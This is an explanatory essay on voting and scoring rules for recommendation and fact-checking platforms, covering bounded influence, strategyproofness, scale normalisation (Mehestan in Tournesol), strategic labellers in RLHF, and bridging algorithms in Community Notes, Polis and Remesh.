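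3. The spring adds $1/L$ to the slope for every unit that $m$ increases, and the participants' part never falls as $m$ increases. Starting from the old result, the new slope must therefore reach zero within a distance of $LD$.

The slope jumps upwards at each participant's own score. The new result is the point where the slope reaches or jumps across zero, so the result has moved by at most $LD$.

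The proof fails at the first step for the mean, because a participant's contribution to the slope has no upper limit. It does work for other rules in which each pull has a limit and a spring resists it. These include the version for uncertain scores and the low-quantile variant that Tournesol uses to favour videos that opposed groups both accept. The bound doesn't cover a participant's influence at other stages, such as putting everyone's scores on a common scale, which needs its own protection.

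### What the protection costs

The rule treats honest high scores the same as dishonest ones. If only three fully trusted residents have seen a brilliant film and all give it a 5, its overall score is 0.3. A competent film that a hundred residents give a 1 has an overall score of 1, so it ranks higher.

Limiting each voter's influence disadvantages less trusted communities more. If all fifty people in a mountain village give a film about their valley a score of 5, Tournesol's trust rules give them a combined voting right of about 6, so the film gets 0.6. If all fifty were fully trusted, it would get 5.

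Every rule with the same bound has this limitation. If a video's score starts at 0 and each full voting right can move it by at most 0.1, it takes at least fifty full voting rights to reach 5. The broadcaster could choose a larger $L$. With $L = 1$, five residents would be enough, but one hacked account could move any video's score by 1. In Hoang and colleagues' simulations, larger values of $L$ made the scores more accurate when most users were trustworthy. It may be better to ask more residents to judge videos that have had a promising start.

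The scores of videos with few judgments stay near zero, so the broadcaster must also decide what quality a score of zero represents. If zero represented the average quality of the videos residents had judged, a video nobody had watched would rank above roughly half of them.

Allouah and colleagues also built a version of the mean that satisfies the bound. It moves extreme scores to the nearest edge of an interval around a regularised median, then averages all the scores. The interval widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −5 and 5 and $L = 0.1$, the rule gives the exact mean once 400 people with full voting rights have taken part. Unlike a median, this version takes account of how strongly people feel, so 51 mildly satisfied residents don't necessarily outvote 49 who are appalled.

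### When honesty is the best strategy

Lipschitz resilience limits how much a participant can change the result by misreporting her preferences, but it doesn't remove the incentive to do so. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win. They proved that any such rule that is strategyproof must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

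Under the Borda rule, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings. In the earlier example, the football film beat the documentary by 1,480 points to 1,040, although 520 of the 1,000 residents ranked the documentary first, football second and the history programme third. If those 520 falsely put football last, football gets 960 points, history gets 1,000, and the documentary wins with 1,040. In a close enough contest, a single voter can change the result this way.

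The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof, even against groups, when the options lie on a line and preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that each person has one ideal point and likes a result less the further it moves away in either direction. Suppose a resident's ideal is 2 and the median is 3. Her vote is already below the median, so reporting −100 changes nothing. Reporting a number above 3 can only push the median further from her ideal.

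With an even number of voters, the details matter. If two people report 0 and 1 and the site takes the midpoint, the first can get exactly 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's solution was to add fictitious voters at fixed points. The spring in the regularised median does the same job. With $n$ full voting rights and no uncertainty, the result equals the ordinary median after adding $n+1$ fictitious voters at

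$$-nL,\; -(n-2)L,\; \dots,\; (n-2)L,\; nL.$$

With one real voter at 5, the fictitious voters are at −0.1 and 0.1, and the median of the three numbers is 0.1, as before. Moulin's result therefore also applies to the regularised median.

Tournesol as a whole has no such guarantee. Its adjustment for uncertainty gives people a reason to exaggerate, because an uncertain score has more influence the further it is from the result. Allouah and colleagues also leave open whether their full voting system, which rescales the scores before combining them, is strategyproof.

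Single-peaked preferences are a questionable assumption for a recommendation site. If a resident gives the documentary 1 and the result is 2, the assumption implies that she wants its score to fall, but if she mainly wants it to appear above a celebrity clip, she would rather the score rose and should report 5. Strategyproofness also doesn't protect against the attacker, because he can honestly report that he wants the documentary as low as possible.

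### Voting on several numbers at once

Suppose the broadcaster asks residents to vote on two numbers at once, such as the weights its algorithm should give to local relevance and entertainment. Each vote is then a point on a plane. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes. Each voter again pulls the result with one unit of force, now toward her own point.

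El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, studied how much voters can gain by lying under this rule. No minority can move the result to any point it chooses, even if its members work together. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that moving a vote directly away from the result leaves the result unchanged, so exaggerating doesn't help, but a voter can still gain by moving their vote in a different direction.

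El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters, one of them so far to the right that her pull on the result always points right. The result lies where the three equal pulls cancel out, which requires them to be 120° apart. One of the other two voters can move the result closer to her ideal by reporting a false point. If she reports honestly, the result can be up to about 1.15 times as far from her ideal as when she lies. They then prove that this factor has no upper limit that holds in every case.

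The worst cases arise when voters disagree mainly along one dimension. If residents split into two distant camps over entertainment, the camps' pulls cancel out anywhere between them, so a small extra pull moves the result a long way on entertainment. Local relevance is much harder to shift. A voter who cares about both therefore gets more from her vote by directing it mostly at entertainment. If everyone does this, the votes become even more polarised and the reward for lying grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of this vicious cycle, but add that a voter can gain a lot only if her ideal lies in a very particular place.

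They do prove an approximate guarantee. Let $g(s)$ be the result when a voter reports $s$, and let $t$ be her true ideal. The rule is *α-strategyproof* if honesty never leaves the result more than $1+\alpha$ times as far from her ideal as a lie would:

$$\|g(t) - t\| \leq (1+\alpha)\,\|g(s) - t\|.$$

Suppose the votes have at least five dimensions and the other voters' reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution. With enough voters, the geometric median then very probably satisfies this condition, up to an arbitrarily small error, for an $\alpha$ that depends on how unevenly the other votes resist a pull. If the result is $\Lambda$ times as hard to move in the stiffest direction as in the easiest, then

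$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}} - 1 \;\leq\; \alpha \;\leq\; \Lambda - 1.$$

When resistance is equal in all directions, $\alpha$ is 0 and honesty is essentially the best strategy. The guarantee allows a factor of at least 1.25 when $\Lambda = 4$ and at least 5 when $\Lambda = 100$. It also assumes that the voter cares equally about every dimension, and it is weaker if she cares most about the polarised ones. Independence is a strong assumption too, because it rules out campaigns that tell thousands of followers what to report.

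Another option is to take the median of each number separately. This *coordinate-wise median* is strategyproof for individuals, though not for groups. In two dimensions, Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that a generalised form of it is the only continuous, strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike. But the coordinate-wise median can give absurd results when the numbers constrain one another, as shares of a budget do. If three residents each want to spend the whole budget on a different one of news, drama and sport, the median share for each category is zero and the station spends nothing. The geometric median would give each category a third of the budget.

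Video scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so Tournesol can safely combine them one video at a time. Each participant's unit of force therefore applies to each video separately, and a participant who judges a thousand videos can influence the scores of all of them.

### What honesty costs in training language models

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), labellers compare pairs of answers, a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the usual statistical model, Bradley-Terry, ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule would. *Open Problems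 in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that labellers who understand this can have a reason to misreport their judgements.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that estimate each labeller's preferences separately and then try to serve the whole group. In one of their examples with two labellers, answer A has 0.5 of each of two features, while answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. The first labeller values only the first feature, and the second labeller values only the second. A has the higher total value because it gives each labeller 0.5, while B gives the first labeller 0.75 and the second nothing. But if the first labeller falsely claims to dislike the second feature as much as he likes the first, his claim cancels out the second labeller's preference and the method chooses B.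 They also prove that, for one existing method, a single strategic labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad.

Requiring a method to be strategyproof, so that no labeller can gain by lying, can reduce the average benefit even further. With $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, which implies that the method must either obey one labeller or always choose between the same two options. For example, suppose each of 100 labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. A method that obeys one labeller picks that labeller's favourite, so the average benefit is 0.01 instead of 0.99.

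Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding an assumption and accepting approximate honesty. Their method estimates each labeller's weights, takes the coordinate-wise median, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimate. Their bound on what a labeller can gain by lying halves when each labeller makes four times as many comparisons. The benefit lost also shrinks as labellers and comparisons increase, but comparisons have to increase faster. With ten times as many labellers, each needs about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep one part of the bound on this loss from growing.

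The method also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently within certain limits. This often fails, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. The method also needs the median labeller's weights to be close to the average. A minority with intense views could pull the average away from the median, and the method would then largely ignore that minority.

Later work gives more optimistic results for choices between two options, which Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem leaves out. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider a model that faces a known mix of such choices. They assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features. Taking a majority vote on each choice is then strategyproof, because a false answer can only make that choice worse for the person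 who gives it. Another strategyproof rule is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random for each choice and does what that person would do.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard RLHF is strategyproof if labellers make no errors, the mix of choices is the same in use as in training, and the model answers at random in the proportions it has learned. Developers usually train the model further to favour high-scoring answers, which can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

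Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to lie, but it can still reduce the group's total benefit, and in the worst case this loss has no limit. If one person would gain 1,000 from an answer and 99 others would each lose 1, the answer would bring a total gain of 901, but the rule would choose it only 1% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such extreme case in four sets of real judgements, covering kidney allocation, self-driving cars, language models' answers and WeBuildAI's food donations. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible benefit in each. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt, not in which side they took. People disagreed more over the language models' answers, and some would have done better if the model had chosen between the answers by tossing a coin.

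## Putting voters' scores on a common scale

Limiting each resident's influence is fair only if a score of 5 means the same thing from everyone, which it usually doesn't. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) collected 36 ratings from each participant in three countries. Japanese participants gave higher ratings on average and used the ends of the scale for 26% of their ratings, compared with 48% for Argentines and 47% for Italians. Most of the difference in rating levels between countries disappeared when the researchers measured each rating against that participant's own average and spread.

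*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found that differences in how people use a scale are largely idiosyncratic and only weakly related to standard demographic facts. A site therefore can't correct for these differences by adjusting for age or education, and has to work from each person's own scores.

### Why preferences have no natural unit

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to measure the strength of a preference through choices between gambles. Suppose a resident called Paula has no preference between two offers. The first is that the site will certainly promote a football film. The second is a 25% chance that it will promote a hospital documentary and a 75% chance that it will promote a history programme. Paula's score for the football film is then a quarter of the way up from her score for the history programme to her score for the documentary.

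Scores of 0 for the history programme, 1 for the football film and 4 for the documentary express this. Scores of −5, −4 and −1 express it equally well. In general, if a list of scores $\theta$ fits all of a person's choices, so does

$$s\,\theta + \tau$$

for any stretch $s > 0$ and any shift $\tau$. Paula's choices determine the order of the videos and the relative sizes of the gaps, but not the zero or the unit.

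None of her choices can therefore show whether a gap of 1 in her scores matters more to her than a gap of 1 in her neighbour Marcel's scores matters to him. This is the problem of *interpersonal comparison*. A site that averages raw scores still has this problem, because averaging treats everyone's units as equal.

### Two reviewers who agree

Suppose Paula and Marcel have exactly the same preferences. Paula is like Hoang's complaining Parisian and takes 5 off everything, while Marcel is like his exaggerating Marseillais and multiplies everything by 4. Each has judged three of four videos:

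| Video | Shared opinion | Paula | Marcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital documentary | 4 | −1 | – | −1 |
| Football film | 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| History programme | 0 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Celebrity gossip | −1 | – | −4 | −4 |

The average puts the football film first, although both reviewers think the documentary is much better. The documentary ranks lower because only the harsh reviewer scored it. If both had scored all four videos, the average would have put them in the right order.

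Allouah and colleagues call the property that this average lacks *sparse unanimity*. Let $\theta^*$ be a list of scores that everyone shares. A voting rule is sparsely unanimous if, for every such list, there is a number $N_0$ for which the rule recovers $\theta^*$, up to a stretch and a shift, whenever three conditions hold:

- each voter's scores are a stretched and shifted copy of $\theta^*$ on the videos that voter judged;
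- any two voters have at least one pair of videos in common that each of them scored differently;
- more than $N_0$ voters have judged each video.

$N_0$ may depend on $\theta^*$ but not on who judged which videos, so the rule has to work even if the harshest residents all judge the same video.

The site has to use other people's scores to know how good Paula's best video is. It isn't enough to normalise each person's scores separately, for example by setting their lowest score to 0 and their highest to 1. Suppose everyone agrees that a hundred videos are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and each resident judges the two worst videos and one other. The third video then gets a 1 whether it is worth 3 or 100, so 98 videos tie for first place. Allouah and colleagues proved that the same construction is a counterexample to a broad class of methods that normalise each voter's scores separately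 and then combine them one video at a time.

### How Mehestan finds a common scale

Their solution, *Mehestan*, uses the videos that people have both judged. It has four steps.

1. **Normalise.** Set each voter's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1. Write the result as $\tilde\theta$.
2. **Stretch.** For each pair of videos that voters $n$ and $m$ both judged, divide $m$'s gap by $n$'s gap, ignoring signs. The average of these ratios, $s_{nm}$, is in effect $m$'s vote on how far to stretch $n$'s scores. A robust average of all such votes gives $n$'s stretch, $s_n$.
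3. **Shift.** For each video that both judged, calculate $s_m\tilde\theta_{ma} - s_n\tilde\theta_{na}$. The average, $\tau_{nm}$, is $m$'s vote on $n$'s shift, and a robust average of the votes gives $\tau_n$.
4. **Combine.** Take the regularised median of the adjusted scores, $s_n\tilde\theta_{na} + \tau_n$, for each video $a$.

Paula and Marcel have one pair in common, the football film and the history programme. After the first step, the gap between the two items' scores is 0.25 for Paula and 0.5 for Marcel. Paula's scores would need a stretch of 2 to match Marcel's gap, while his would need a stretch of 0.5 to match hers. Each voter's average also includes a stretch of 1 for their own scale, so the plain averages are 1.5 for Paula and 0.75 for Marcel.

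Marcel's stretched scores are now 0.375 higher than Paula's on both shared videos. Each votes for a shift of 0 for themselves, so Paula moves up by half the difference and Marcel moves down by half:

| Video | Normalised (Paula, Marcel) | Stretched (Paula, Marcel) | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital documentary | 1, – | 1.5, – | 1.69 |
| Football film | 0.25, 1 | 0.375, 0.75 | 0.56 |
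| History programme | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.375 | 0.19 |
| Celebrity gossip | –, 0 | –, 0 | −0.19 |

They now agree on both shared videos, and the documentary ranks first. Its lead over the football film is three times the football film's lead over the history programme, which matches their shared opinion.

If the scaling steps used plain averages, an attacker could exploit them to damage other people's votes, for example by trying to shrink Paula's scores until she seemed almost indifferent between the documentary and the football film. Mehestan therefore uses Allouah and colleagues' robust mean. Once enough people take part, this equals the ordinary mean, so every voter who shares $\theta^*$ gets the same overall stretch and shift.

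### Unanimity and bounded influence together

Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan is both sparsely unanimous and $L$-Lipschitz resilient. The proof adds up the ways an attacker with a full voting right can affect a video's score. The attacker's votes on other people's stretches can move the score by at most $L/7$. Changes to their shifts add at most $5L/7$, mostly because a wrong stretch also distorts the calculation of the shift. The attacker's own score for the video adds the remaining $L/7$.

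The number of voters that the theorem requires for each video is

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap in } \theta^*}{\text{smallest non-zero gap in } \theta^*}\right)^2.$$

For the four videos, the largest gap is 5 and the smallest is 1, so $L = 0.1$ gives 80 × 25 = 2,000 voters per video. This is a worst-case figure, and in this example 140 residents who vote like Paula and 140 who vote like Marcel are enough to produce exactly the scores in the last column. But if two of the videos differed by only 0.1, the theorem would require 200,000 voters per video. Halving $L$ to give more protection doubles the requirement, and Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

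The condition that any two voters have scored the same pair of videos is even harder to meet on an open site. Recovering a unanimous preference is also a very weak test, because residents who all agree have little need for a vote. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule that bounds each voter's influence can always recover a preference shared by only a majority of active voters.

Simulations gave some idea of the effects of lower participation. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues generated 150 voters with the same underlying preferences over 300 options, randomly stretched and shifted each voter's scores, and hid most of them. They also removed the scores that half the voters gave the best 20% of options and the scores that the other half gave the worst 20%. They ran each test 20 times.

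In tests where the share of options each voter judged varied up to 20%, Mehestan recovered the shared preferences well at the higher rates. Taking the median of raw scores failed, and normalising each voter's scores separately before taking the median never fully recovered the preferences. But separate normalisation did better than Mehestan at the lowest rates. If each voter judges a random 2.5% of 300 options, two voters have only 0.2 options in common on average, so Mehestan has almost nothing to compare.

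The researchers then added malicious voters who all submitted the same random scores for every option. Honest voters judged only about 8% of the options, so when 14% of voters were malicious, the malicious voters outnumbered honest ones by about two to one on a typical option. Mehestan with $L = 0.1$ withstood this much better than a version with no limit on influence, in which attackers could distort the scaling steps. With no attackers, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. Random scores are a fairly crude attack, and someone who chose scores to distort the scaling might do more damage.

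### What if Marcel really does care more?

Mehestan treats every difference in the spread of people's scores as a difference in how they express themselves. If the gaps between Marcel's scores are four times as wide because he cares four times as much, Mehestan removes that difference too. It also amplifies the scores of a resident who is nearly indifferent to everything.

This would be a serious flaw in a method for maximising total satisfaction, but for a vote it seems the lesser mistake. The site can't distinguish strong feelings from exaggeration, and if wider gaps between scores brought more influence, everyone would have a reason to widen them. Marcel can still show that he cares more about one video than another, because Mehestan preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between his scores.

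### The people who set Tournesol's scale

Solidago uses an adapted version of Mehestan. Hoang and colleagues drop the first step because they consider the scores derived from participants' video comparisons reasonably normalised already. However, in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), pairs of participants agreed on which of two designs was better 62% of the time, but on both which was better and by how much only 39% of the time. Part of this gap arose because participants had different standards for calling a preference strong, so Solidago still needs the stretching step.

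It also accounts for uncertainty. Two participants' gaps count towards a stretch only if each gap is at least twice the combined uncertainty of the two scores. If a participant's stretch or shift is uncertain, their adjusted scores affect the final result less.

The most controversial change lets a small group set the scale for everybody else. Solidago selects this group from participants with a trust score of at least 0.1, taking up to 100 who have compared the most videos. It puts the group's scores on a common scale, then fits every other participant's scores to the group's. Ben, who has a trust score of 0.13 from Ana's vouch, could join the group if he compared enough videos. Carl's trust score of 0.015 is too low for him to be eligible.

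These people get no extra votes, but their viewing habits determine how much everyone else's scores count. If they mostly watch science videos, a resident who has judged only local football may have no videos in common with any of them. Her scores then stay on their original scale, however harsh or extreme it is.

Hoang and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. Mehestan's guarantees require active participants, and most Tournesol participants are not active enough. The full method is also too slow for frequent updates on the platform's small four-core server. With 10,000 participants, it has to compare about 50 million pairs of people. Comparing everyone only with a group of 100 reduces this to about 1 million.

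These are good practical reasons, but the change weakens the security argument. Allouah and colleagues, who include two of Solidago's designers, had warned that methods with a fixed set of reference users or items usually fail to be Lipschitz resilient, because the result can jump when the set changes. On Tournesol, the participant in 101st place could compare a few more videos and replace the one in 100th, which might alter many people's scales. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no security guarantee for the whole pipeline. Gradually reducing a participant's role as their activity falls, instead of cutting it off at 100th place, might at least prevent the jump.

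### Where to put zero

Participants on Tournesol mostly compare videos they already think are good, so an average judged video should not score 0, which is the score of an unjudged video.

Solidago corrects for this by subtracting the same amount from everyone's scores, so that about 15% of the scores for judged videos fall below zero. This amounts to assuming that 15% of judged videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. Hoang and colleagues chose 15% because most individual scores were then displayed at around 50 out of 100, which left room to distinguish the best videos. They did not measure how good a random video is. The broadcaster could do so by asking some residents to judge videos drawn at random from its catalogue.

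Solidago then divides all scores by a robust measure of their spread, so that roughly 90% of them lie within one unit of the middle. Each participant has the same total weight in this measure, however many videos they have judged. Without this scaling, the limit of $L = 0.1$ on each voting right could be a large or a tiny part of the scale.

Subtracting the same amount from everyone can't correct for differences in how selective people are. In a simulation with 30 participants and 100 videos, Hoang and colleagues varied how strongly participants preferred to judge good videos. The final scores became less accurate as this preference grew. The loss of accuracy was greatest when the scaling stage had a very strict limit on influence, because that stage hardly rescaled anyone under such a limit.

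### Using rankings instead

A site could keep only each resident's ranking of the videos, since stretching and shifting the scores never changes it. Paula ranks the documentary first, then the football film, then the history programme. Marcel ranks the football film first, then the history programme, then the gossip. Together, these rankings give the correct order of all four.

But rankings don't remove the problem of people judging different videos. Under the Borda rule, the football film gets 3 points and the documentary gets 2. Rankings also discard how strongly each person prefers one video to another. If three residents slightly prefer the football film and two think the documentary is far better, the rankings show only a three-to-two preference for the football film.

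In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that with three or more options, the only rule for combining rankings that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions is a dictatorship. One of the conditions is that the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Allouah and colleagues use scores partly to avoid this result, but Amartya Sen showed that scores alone aren't enough if each person's scale can still be stretched and shifted separately. Mehestan avoids the result by dropping the condition about pairs. Paula's score for the history programme helps determine how much her scale is stretched, so it can affect whether the documentary beats the football film.

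Scores can be useful even when people's scales are very unreliable. Allouah and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah that a method using scores can beat any method using only rankings, even if each reviewer distorts the scores arbitrarily while preserving their order.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) combines ratings with comparisons. Five experts rated sets of 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The ratings were noisier overall, but the rankings from comparisons had arbitrary units, so a painting's position in one category could not be compared with positions in another. The researchers therefore took the order from the comparisons and set the scale using ratings on which the experts largely agreed. The broadcaster would need a similar way to set a common scale if it ranked comedies and documentaries separately and then had to choose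 between the best of each for its front page.

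## Scoring what opposed groups both accept

Even when everyone's scores mean the same thing, the broadcaster has to decide what kind of support should put a video on its front page. Suppose a company wants to build a wind farm near the mountain villages. Sixty townspeople favour the plan, forty villagers oppose it, and all of them are fully trusted. They have scored three films about it:

| Film | Each townsperson's score | Each villager's score | First choices | Average | Lower group's score |
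|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign film for the wind farm | 3 | −5 | 60 | −0.2 | −5 |
| Campaign film against it | −1 | 5 | 40 | 1.4 | −1 |
| Neutral explainer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The first film wins a majority vote because sixty people prefer it to either of the others. The second wins on average score because the villagers love it and the townspeople mind it only a little. The explainer is nobody's favourite, but it is the only film that neither group dislikes. Choosing it is an example of *bridging*, which means favouring options that are acceptable to people who usually disagree.

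The regularised median favours the majority here. The film campaigning for the wind farm scores 2, the explainer 1 and the film against it −1. If the same sixty people agree on most local questions, the villagers will hardly ever see their views on the front page.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known bridging system is X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if people who tend to disagree about other notes rate it as helpful. Meta uses the same core algorithm.

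The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

- The constant $\mu$ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept $i_u$ is higher for a generous rater.
- The note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for everything else.
- The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ represent viewpoints. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

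The model estimates all these numbers together from the ratings, without labels for which side each rater is on. It does this by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. Raters who consistently agree with one another get factors of the same sign. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two signs *camps*.

Only the note's intercept is used as its score. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives a note the status "currently rated helpful" if its intercept is at least 0.40 and "currently rated not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between get the status "needs more ratings".

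The next table shows why the intercept measures support across camps. In this example, the two camps have factors of 1 and −1, and the constant plus each rater's intercept equals 0.4. The penalties, 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors, come from *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The note has about 60 ratings, roughly the average.

| Who rates the note | Helpful ratings | Note intercept | Note factor |
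|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps equally, and everyone finds it helpful | 100% | 0.52 | 0 |
| Both camps equally, and only the first finds it helpful | 50% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% from the first camp, and only that camp finds it helpful | 90% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| The first camp only, and everyone finds it helpful | 100% | 0.10 | 0.49 |

In the second row, the model has to predict 1 for one camp and 0 for the other. Raising the intercept raises both predictions, while raising the factor raises one and lowers the other, so the factor explains nearly all of the split. The third row shows that extra supporters from the same camp don't help. In the last row, nobody from the second camp has rated the note, so either term could explain the enthusiasm. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors, so the model attributes most of the enthusiasm to the factor. Only the first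 note scores above 0.40.

The penalty also pulls the intercepts of notes with few ratings towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness on every note. A note whose intercept would settle at 0.6 with unlimited ratings needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.45 needs 72. The regularisation term in Tournesol's median has a similar effect on videos with few judgements.

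### Few notes appear, and they appear late

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. Although 60% of ratings were "helpful", only 7.9% of notes had the status "helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours before a published note appears.

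Many notes are poor or unnecessary, so a low publication rate is not a failure in itself. It is more worrying that users never saw the accurate notes on 74% of the misleading posts that had them, according to a study that Truong and colleagues cite. The problem may also reinforce itself, because people whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing them. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

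Researchers disagree about whether the notes reduce the sharing of misinformation. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, cite studies in which the notes reduced sharing. Truong and colleagues cite similar studies, but also others that cast doubt on the effect soon after a post appears and on posts from influential users. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found introducing Community Notes did not reduce engagement with misinformation, because the notes came too late.

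These findings can be reconciled. A note that arrives after 26 hours can slow later sharing, but most of the sharing may already have happened. Most misleading posts never display a note at all. A study of posts that received a note can therefore find a real benefit while a study of all misleading posts finds almost none.

### Raters who coordinate

Bridging gives some protection against fake accounts, because a thousand identical supporters look like a single camp. But the model estimates people's viewpoints only from their ratings, so a coordinated group can try to look like a cross-section of the public. Selvam and colleagues tested this attack on the core model, using notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores. They found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of these notes over the threshold.

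They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's intercept. This can happen because each new rating changes both the note's intercept and its factor, and the two changes can work against each other. The model therefore lacks monotonicity, which Tournesol's preference model has for changes to existing comparisons.

The 10.7% figure overstates the risk on the live site because the test left out X's other defences. These include a search for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period in which a promising note collects more ratings. X has also added protections in response to the study. X could commission such a study, and outsiders could check it, because X publishes both the code and the ratings.

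Suppressing a good note may be easier than publishing a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When 2,000 raters each judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With 20,000 notes and realistic, much sparser ratings, it failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes in every scenario they tried, even though all the raters were honest.

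They then added raters who deliberately marked down notes that deserved publication. The algorithm's filter, which removes people whose ratings often conflict with the final outcome, worked well while these raters were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and marked down every good note, they began to determine the outcomes themselves. The filter stopped detecting them, and only unhelpful notes were published. One contributor in eight voting down every good note is an extreme scenario for the whole site, but much less so for a single subject that only a few hundred contributors follow.

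### Notes written by AI

X also lets AI programs propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the system and finds that AI notes arrive faster and increase the number of helpful notes on display. It cites a report from the publication Indicator that eight bots now write half of all notes. Human contributors' ratings still decide which notes X shows.

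In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.1% of notes from a language model reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. 1.1% of the model's notes ended up as "not helpful", compared with 4.1% of human notes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because AI writers had to submit later and so collected fewer ratings. The model still had a higher success rate than 85% of individual human writers, which is possible if a minority of experienced people write most of the successful human notes.

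This is a sensible division of labour, since a program that can only propose notes gets no vote. But it increases the demand for ratings. If bots double the number of notes while the number of raters stays the same, each note gets half as many ratings on average, and the penalty keeps more good notes below 0.40.

### Polis multiplies approval rates

Polis, the consultation platform that sorts participants into opinion groups, takes a more direct approach. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' approval rates:

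$$\prod_g a_g,$$

where $a_g$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees with the statement. If 90% of townspeople and 10% of villagers agree, the score is 0.09. If 60% of each group agree, it is 0.36. Polis calls this *group-informed consensus*, and Taiwan used the platform when it drew up its national policy on ridesharing.

Remesh, which the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lowest group's approval rate instead. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two rules can imply different meanings of bridging. Suppose one group has 70 people, the other has 30, and 60 people in all approve of a statement. Remesh's score is highest when 60% of each group approve. Polis's score is highest when 30 people from each group approve, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one. The product of the two approval rates is then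 0.43, compared with 0.36 when 60% of each group approve. Polis's score in effect counts pairs of supporters from opposite groups, so it favours equal numbers of supporters from each group, whereas Remesh's favours equal approval rates.

### Tournesol's low quantile

Tournesol scores videos without looking for groups. It replaces the regularised median, which has half of the voting rights below it, with a low *quantile*, the 20% quantile, which has a fifth below it. A video can only have a high 20% quantile if about four fifths of the voting rights support a high score.

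The rule works by making complaints stronger than praise. A participant whose score is below the current result $m$ pulls it down with her full voting right. One whose score is above it pulls it up with only a fraction $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of hers. Leaving aside the adjustment for uncertain scores, the result minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_{x_n < m} w_n\,(m - x_n) + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{x_n > m} w_n\,(x_n - m).$$

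Tournesol sets $\alpha = 0.2$, so the upward fraction is a quarter. With many voters, the two sides balance when the voters above have four times the voting right of the voters below. The limit of $L$ per unit of voting right still holds.

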